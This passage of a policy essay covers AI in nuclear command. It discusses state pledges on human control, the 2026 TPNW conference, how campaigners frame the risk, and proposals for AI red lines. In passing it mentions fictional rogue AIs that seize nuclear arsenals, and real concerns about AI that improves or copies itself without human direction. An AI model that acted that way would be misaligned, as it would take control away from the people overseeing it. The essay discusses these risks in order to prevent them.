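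The Russian pledge is harder to test. The government called the decisive role of human judgment "an immutable constant" despite technological progress, and mentioned strict oversight by the country's top leaders. Even Perimeter could meet that description, since officers in a bunker apparently have to approve a launch. Neither government answered the Assembly's request to explain how human control works in practice.

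The Assembly's wider work on military AI has not gone further. Governments held informal exchanges on military uses of AI in 2026 under the companion resolution, and Kimball called the exchanges inconclusive. Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for that autumn but did not require anyone to propose a new text. It is unclear whether Mexico proposed one or whether the Assembly voted again.

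### The TPNW conference

The parties to the TPNW held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty had 75 parties, one more than in October 2025. Twenty-six countries that had signed but not ratified it also attended, as did 46 observers.

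In their declaration, the parties warned that using AI and similar technologies in nuclear command or early warning could "elevate the risks" from nuclear weapons. They were more explicit than the Assembly had been about early warning, one of the areas where AI is closest to use. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and described an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in security policy as "imperative".

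These governments are the campaigners' closest allies, and no nuclear-armed state was present, so they had no need to compromise with one. Even so, they reportedly called for human control, which is less than the "permanent firewall" that the doctors' federation IPPNW wants. Their declaration did not change any state's nuclear command, because they had already given up nuclear weapons.

Melissa Parke of ICAN said the conference had nevertheless affected the nuclear powers. She cited a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans, which opened the week before, and an expanded French compensation law for victims of French tests. She said both governments knew the issue would be important at the conference.

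The timing suggests that the conference may have played a part, since a coming conference can give officials a reason to finish something. But veterans and people who lived near the test sites had pressed for recognition for decades, and neither measure could have been drawn up in a week. Parke's examples give some support to the idea that a treaty can influence governments outside it. Because both measures concern harm from past tests, they are not evidence that the treaty has influenced how those governments use AI.

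### Influence that someone could check

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a better-documented claim to influence. It says it helped get a fail-safe review into the 2022 defence act, and outsiders can look up the law, ask legislators what the group contributed and confirm that the review took place. The review covered nuclear safety in general, with no special focus on AI. No comparable public record links a campaign group to any nuclear-armed state's pledge on AI.

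Such a trail may appear later. Declassified memos eventually showed what American officials told one another after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Records of the talks before the Biden and Xi statement may one day show whether anyone cited ICAN, the Arms Control Association or the commission's report, or whether officials reached agreement without needing to cite anything.

A promise to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons is weak evidence of campaigners' influence, because the governments that made it probably had no plans to do otherwise. It would be better evidence if a nuclear-armed government met one of Kimball's other demands after pressure from campaigners, by keeping AI out of its nuclear targeting or giving up launch on warning, because it would be changing something its own officers wanted to keep. Concerns about AI have not led any nuclear-armed government to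 publicly agree to either.

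## Whether linking AI to nuclear disarmament helps or hinders agreement

Campaigners disagree about how to describe the danger so that nuclear-armed governments might give up things their own officers would rather keep. Some present AI as one more reason to abolish nuclear weapons. Others leave abolition out, hoping that governments will accept limits on software if they are not also asked to give up their warheads. The choice matters because the way a danger is described usually implies a remedy, and people who accept the description may not notice what it leaves out.

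Four frames are common:

| Frame | Cause of the danger | Who is responsible | Remedy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine that launches | A computer with the power to fire | Any government that gives it that power | A promise that a person will decide | What that person knows |
| The unreliable adviser | Software that misleads or rushes people | Armed forces and their suppliers | Limits, tests and more time | Whether anyone should have the weapons |
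| The weapon that should not exist | Nuclear weapons | States that own them or rely on an ally's | A ban | Which uses of AI are worse than others |
| The second arms race | Competition to build the most powerful AI | Companies and governments | An agreement to slow down | Simple software already in nuclear command |

Almost everyone can agree that AI should not launch nuclear weapons. As Vox noted, nobody appears to be building an AI doomsday machine, so governments lose nothing by promising not to build one. The danger is that a government makes this promise and then treats the subject as closed. According to Deen's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said in March 2026 that states broadly agreed on keeping human control but not on how to define it or put it into practice.

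An easy promise can also lead to discussion of harder problems. Three weeks after Presidents Biden and Xi made their promise, Saltini and Pan (2024) used it to introduce *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article on managing the other risks of AI in nuclear command. So framing the issue around launch decisions doesn't always draw attention away from decision support, at least among specialists.

All four frames leave out the cases where software might help. In February 2025 Lin (2025) used the Perplexity chatbot to search for recent works on AI and nuclear weapons. It found several hundred, and after he excluded military writing and work on arms control uses, most of the rest were negative. A chatbot search is a rough measure, but the result is consistent with the complaint by Britain, France and the United States that the General Assembly's resolution contained too little about benefits.

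### Films and the Doomsday Clock

Most people probably know the idea of a machine that launches nuclear weapons from films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer starts a nuclear war against the people who built it. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. Both plots need a machine with its own goals, and a radar program that slightly overstates a threat would not fill that role.

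The Future of Life Institute tried to dramatise the danger of AI as an unreliable adviser in its short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023). In the film, the American and Chinese armed forces have built AI into their nuclear command when a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. The officers are still in charge, but the software speeds everything up, and they lose control of events before they understand them. This scenario is much closer to what Kimball and Shanahan fear than *The Terminator* is. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the film left viewers worried about AI decision support in particular or just about AI in general.

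The institute's earlier film *Slaughterbots* (2017), about tiny drones that hunt people down, reached a very large audience, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. Nine years later, diplomats there still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

There is better evidence that films affected two presidents, though neither film clearly changed a decision. In October 1983, four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". At Camp David in 2023, Biden watched an earlier *Mission: Impossible* film about the same rogue AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a broad order on AI that October, but his staff were already working on it, and he made the nuclear pledge with Xi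 a year later.

Officials can also respond to a part of a film that mattered less to its makers. *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is mainly about how little time a president would have to decide, but the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo disputing the film's low success rate for American interceptors.

The Doomsday Clock is vaguer than any of these films. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used it since 1947 to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself, and in January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The clock originally stood for nuclear danger but now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI, so a reader can't tell how much AI contributed to the latest move, or whether nuclear command was the reason. The announcement gets news coverage every year, but evidence that it changes policy is hard to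 find, and New START expired nine days after the latest announcement.

### How campaigns choose a weapon and describe it

Campaigners have won bans on some weapons and ignored others that do comparable harm. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, attributed much of this difference to a few well-connected organisations, whose choices other groups tend to follow.

Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that academics had been raising the subject of autonomous weapons since 2004, but that many people at leading disarmament organisations were bemused by it in 2009. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one said. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged the ethical problem in a 2011 speech, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban in a 2012 report. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee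 of a new campaign. In another Duck of Minerva post, Carpenter credited Human Rights Watch with sharpening the "killer robot" frame, which people had until then confused with objections to ordinary drones.

If Carpenter is right, it matters which organisations took up AI in nuclear command. ICAN made it part of the case for abolition, and the Arms Control Association made it part of arms control. Stop Killer Robots was already focused on weapons that act alone. No organisation has made software that advises officers its main cause, which may be one reason the public has heard so little about it.

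Campaigners who move between organisations also take their methods with them, and the campaign against killer robots took many of its methods from the landmine campaign, including some that fit badly. The landmine campaigners had argued that mines were indiscriminate, and the new campaign said the same about autonomous weapons. But software might learn to tell soldiers from civilians, which a mine never will, and Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that this argument makes autonomous weapons acceptable once they can make that distinction.

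Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists, also saw other differences. The landmine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, and figures from field hospitals. Autonomous weapons cause no typical injury, and a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one with a remote pilot. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so there is no distinct object to ban. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, to ask for a legal duty of human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon, and to press members of the CCW to decide by majority vote, which the convention does not clearly forbid.

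Stop Killer Robots has since put much more emphasis on dignity and human control. Thirty states backed a ban in 2020. By November 2026, 98 supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than backing a ban but still suggests progress. Better framing may have helped persuade these governments, but Russia still has a veto.

The advice to require human control works less well for nuclear weapons than for drones. A treaty requiring human control of every drone strike would outlaw drones that choose and attack targets on their own, but the same requirement for nuclear weapons would leave every existing warhead legal as long as a person gave the order.

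### Does human control make the weapons look acceptable?

ICAN calls responsible management of nuclear weapons an illusion, and worries that promises of human control will make the weapons seem more acceptable. Governments do present human control as part of responsible management. Britain, France and the United States made their 2022 pledge to maintain it in a paper called "Principles and responsible practices for nuclear weapon states". Whether ICAN is right to worry depends on whether such pledges lead anyone to find the weapons more acceptable.

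A pledge on AI could weaken the push for nuclear disarmament if it calmed people who would otherwise have demanded more. Something similar may have happened in the 1960s, when many protesters objected above all to nuclear tests in the open air, which spread radioactive fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop such tests. The treaty did a great deal of good, but the protest movement faded while governments went on to carry out more tests underground than they had in the air. The historian Paul Boyer later argued that an illusion of diminished risk was one reason Americans lost interest, along with others such as the Vietnam War.

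But in 1963 people were relieved of a danger they had heard about for years, whereas few people have heard of the AI pledges. Support among Americans for dismantling their nuclear arsenal has risen since 2016, even though the pledges were made during that time. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, telling British respondents that a computer controlled Russia's weapons did not change their support for nuclear disarmament, so a promise of human control may not reduce support either. This evidence is indirect, because the weapons were Russian and the scenario was frightening. A better experiment would show half of the respondents their own government's pledge and then ask everyone whether that government should keep its nuclear weapons.

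Most abolitionists seem willing to take the risk. IPPNW went to the July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates to ask for both abolition and a firewall against AI. Bjertén and Varella (2025), writing in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* for a disarmament programme that wants nuclear weapons abolished, called the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command "an important step". Diplomats tried to prevent the resolution from being read as permission to keep the weapons for ever by including the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. A less careful line in the preamble has the Assembly "bearing in mind" that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should contribute to risk reduction, which seems to accept that governments will develop such applications.

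News coverage may not preserve the balance of a carefully drafted statement. When the parties to the TPNW met in New York in December 2026, they called for both an end to reliance on nuclear weapons and human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) led with human control, as did other versions of the same Associated Press story. AI probably brought the conference attention it would not otherwise have had, but the headlines featured a demand that most nuclear-armed governments say they already meet.

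Supporters of limits on AI can reply to ICAN that governments thought their arsenals were acceptable long before anyone asked about AI, and that keeping quiet about it would not change their minds.

### What the disarmament link costs

The General Assembly's First Committee came close to testing this in 2025, when it voted on two resolutions about military AI. The general one passed by 166 votes to 5 according to Klare, or 163 to 5 according to Bjertén and Varella, with 5 abstentions. The one on nuclear command passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. About 50 governments apparently supported the general resolution but not the one on nuclear command.

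The disarmament language may explain some of the gap, but the nuclear resolution also asked governments to publish policies on some of their most secret systems. None of the objections RSIS lists from nuclear-armed states is about disarmament. Governments don't always give their real reasons, though, and the resolution's majority was nearly the same size as the one for the yearly resolution on the TPNW.

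Nuclear weapons are a difficult subject in talks on military AI even when nobody mentions disarmament. In 2023 the US State Department dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) attributes the removal to consultations with allies, which had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration without that sentence.

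The Seoul summit's text then used almost the same sentence, and over 60 countries endorsed it, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States. The text also said that the pledge was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, and that AI should not hinder disarmament efforts. This mild reference to disarmament did not put off those four nuclear-armed states, but none of them voted for the General Assembly's resolution, which emphasized disarmament much more. The stronger link may have reduced support, but the Seoul text also placed lighter demands on those states, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

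Dropping the link would probably not have won over the United States in 2025. The Trump administration voted against the general resolution too and, as Bjertén and Varella reported, called UN efforts to settle how AI develops "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Governments can disagree about AI even when a text leaves out weapons. In November 2026 another General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian draft on governing AI that excluded military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Western governments may have disliked the sponsors more than the text.

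Someone who wants limits on AI could reasonably conclude that campaigners should mention disarmament as little as the Seoul text did, in the hope of winning the votes of the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed it. An abolitionist could answer that those states had already made the promise, so their votes would have changed nothing, and that Mexico and its partners would have had little reason to propose such a text. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times, suggests how campaigners can adapt their messages while keeping the movement's fundamental principles. For ICAN, supporting a text that treated nuclear weapons as permanent would mean giving up the most important of those principles.

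The two demands could also go into separate agreements. States that discuss military AI usually promise to follow the laws of war, but Su and colleagues note that this promise adds little for nuclear weapons, because it is hard to imagine a lawful use of them. They suggest limiting the amount and kinds of AI that states put into their nuclear forces. The nuclear-armed states could negotiate such limits among themselves, as Russia says it would prefer, while other governments kept pressing for disarmament at the UN. Abolitionists would lose some of the very little influence they now have over the limits.

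### AI as a second nuclear arms race

Many campaigners now link AI and nuclear weapons more broadly. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that people can no longer understand or govern "disarming AI and preventing nuclear war" separately. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that arms control shows that even adversaries can agree on rules when their survival depends on it.

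The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weak in some important respects. Governments own nuclear warheads, inspectors can count them, and the uranium or plutonium they need comes from large plants that are difficult to hide. Private companies own most of the leading AI models. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, and anyone who has a copy can make another. The same model might help to write a war plan or a school timetable, so no government is going to give up the technology as a whole.

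Supporters of the comparison can fairly reply that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that satellites can see. Only a few companies can make these chips, which inspectors could count. An agreement to slow down the most advanced AI could therefore use many of the methods of nuclear inspection. Those methods would be much less useful for an agreement on AI in nuclear command, because a fairly small program on an ordinary computer could mislead a president.

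Linking AI to nuclear disarmament can also mislead people about the software. Rauf warned about "AGI" in nuclear command, a term that usually means AI able to match people at most mental work. The programs the US armed forces are known to be developing for missile warning are much narrower. Someone who pictures a superhuman machine may not see a radar classifier as part of the problem.

Talk of an arms race can make governments speed up. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. General Cotton wants to extend the American lead in AI for similar reasons. Polls also show that Americans become more willing to build AI weapons when they hear that another country is doing so. Campaigners who call AI the new bomb want governments to stop,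 but some listeners will conclude that their country has to win the race.

The comparison also raises an old grievance about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats five states differently from all others. A similar treaty for AI might favour the countries that already have the leading companies. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said that a handful of countries and a few billionaires cannot decide the future of AI, and many governments without such companies would agree.

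### From nuclear launch to AI in general

The demand for human control has since spread well beyond weapons. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced in a speech at the UN General Assembly a call for international "red lines" on AI, meaning things that AI should never do or that people should never use it for. More than 200 politicians, scientists and others signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree on these limits by the end of 2026.

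The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested several, including bans on autonomous weapons and on the use of AI in nuclear warfare. The promise by Biden and Xi helps their case, since it shows that two rivals can rule out a use of AI, but it is a weak precedent because neither had wanted to use AI that way. Bans on mass surveillance or on AI that copies itself would require some governments and companies to give up much more. Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on a general set of red lines.

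Britain has made a similar demand. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

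The government's statement does not mention nuclear weapons, but some of the language is familiar from debates about them. At the parliamentary hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne asked about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham went further, saying he wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.

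That is stricter than anything a nuclear-armed state has promised about its own command system. Britain's nuclear pledge covers human control and involvement, but not incident reports or outside experts. In 2025, under Keir Starmer, Britain voted against the resolution that demanded human control of nuclear command. Campaigners could fairly ask why a company's chatbot should face independent checks if software that informs a prime minister about a nuclear attack would not.

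The G20 would be a useful place to ask, because six of the nine nuclear-armed states are members. But if Britain included nuclear command in the compact, it might lose the support of some of those six, for the same reasons they would not support Mexico's resolution. The government will probably be tempted to leave out military uses, as Russia did in its own draft.
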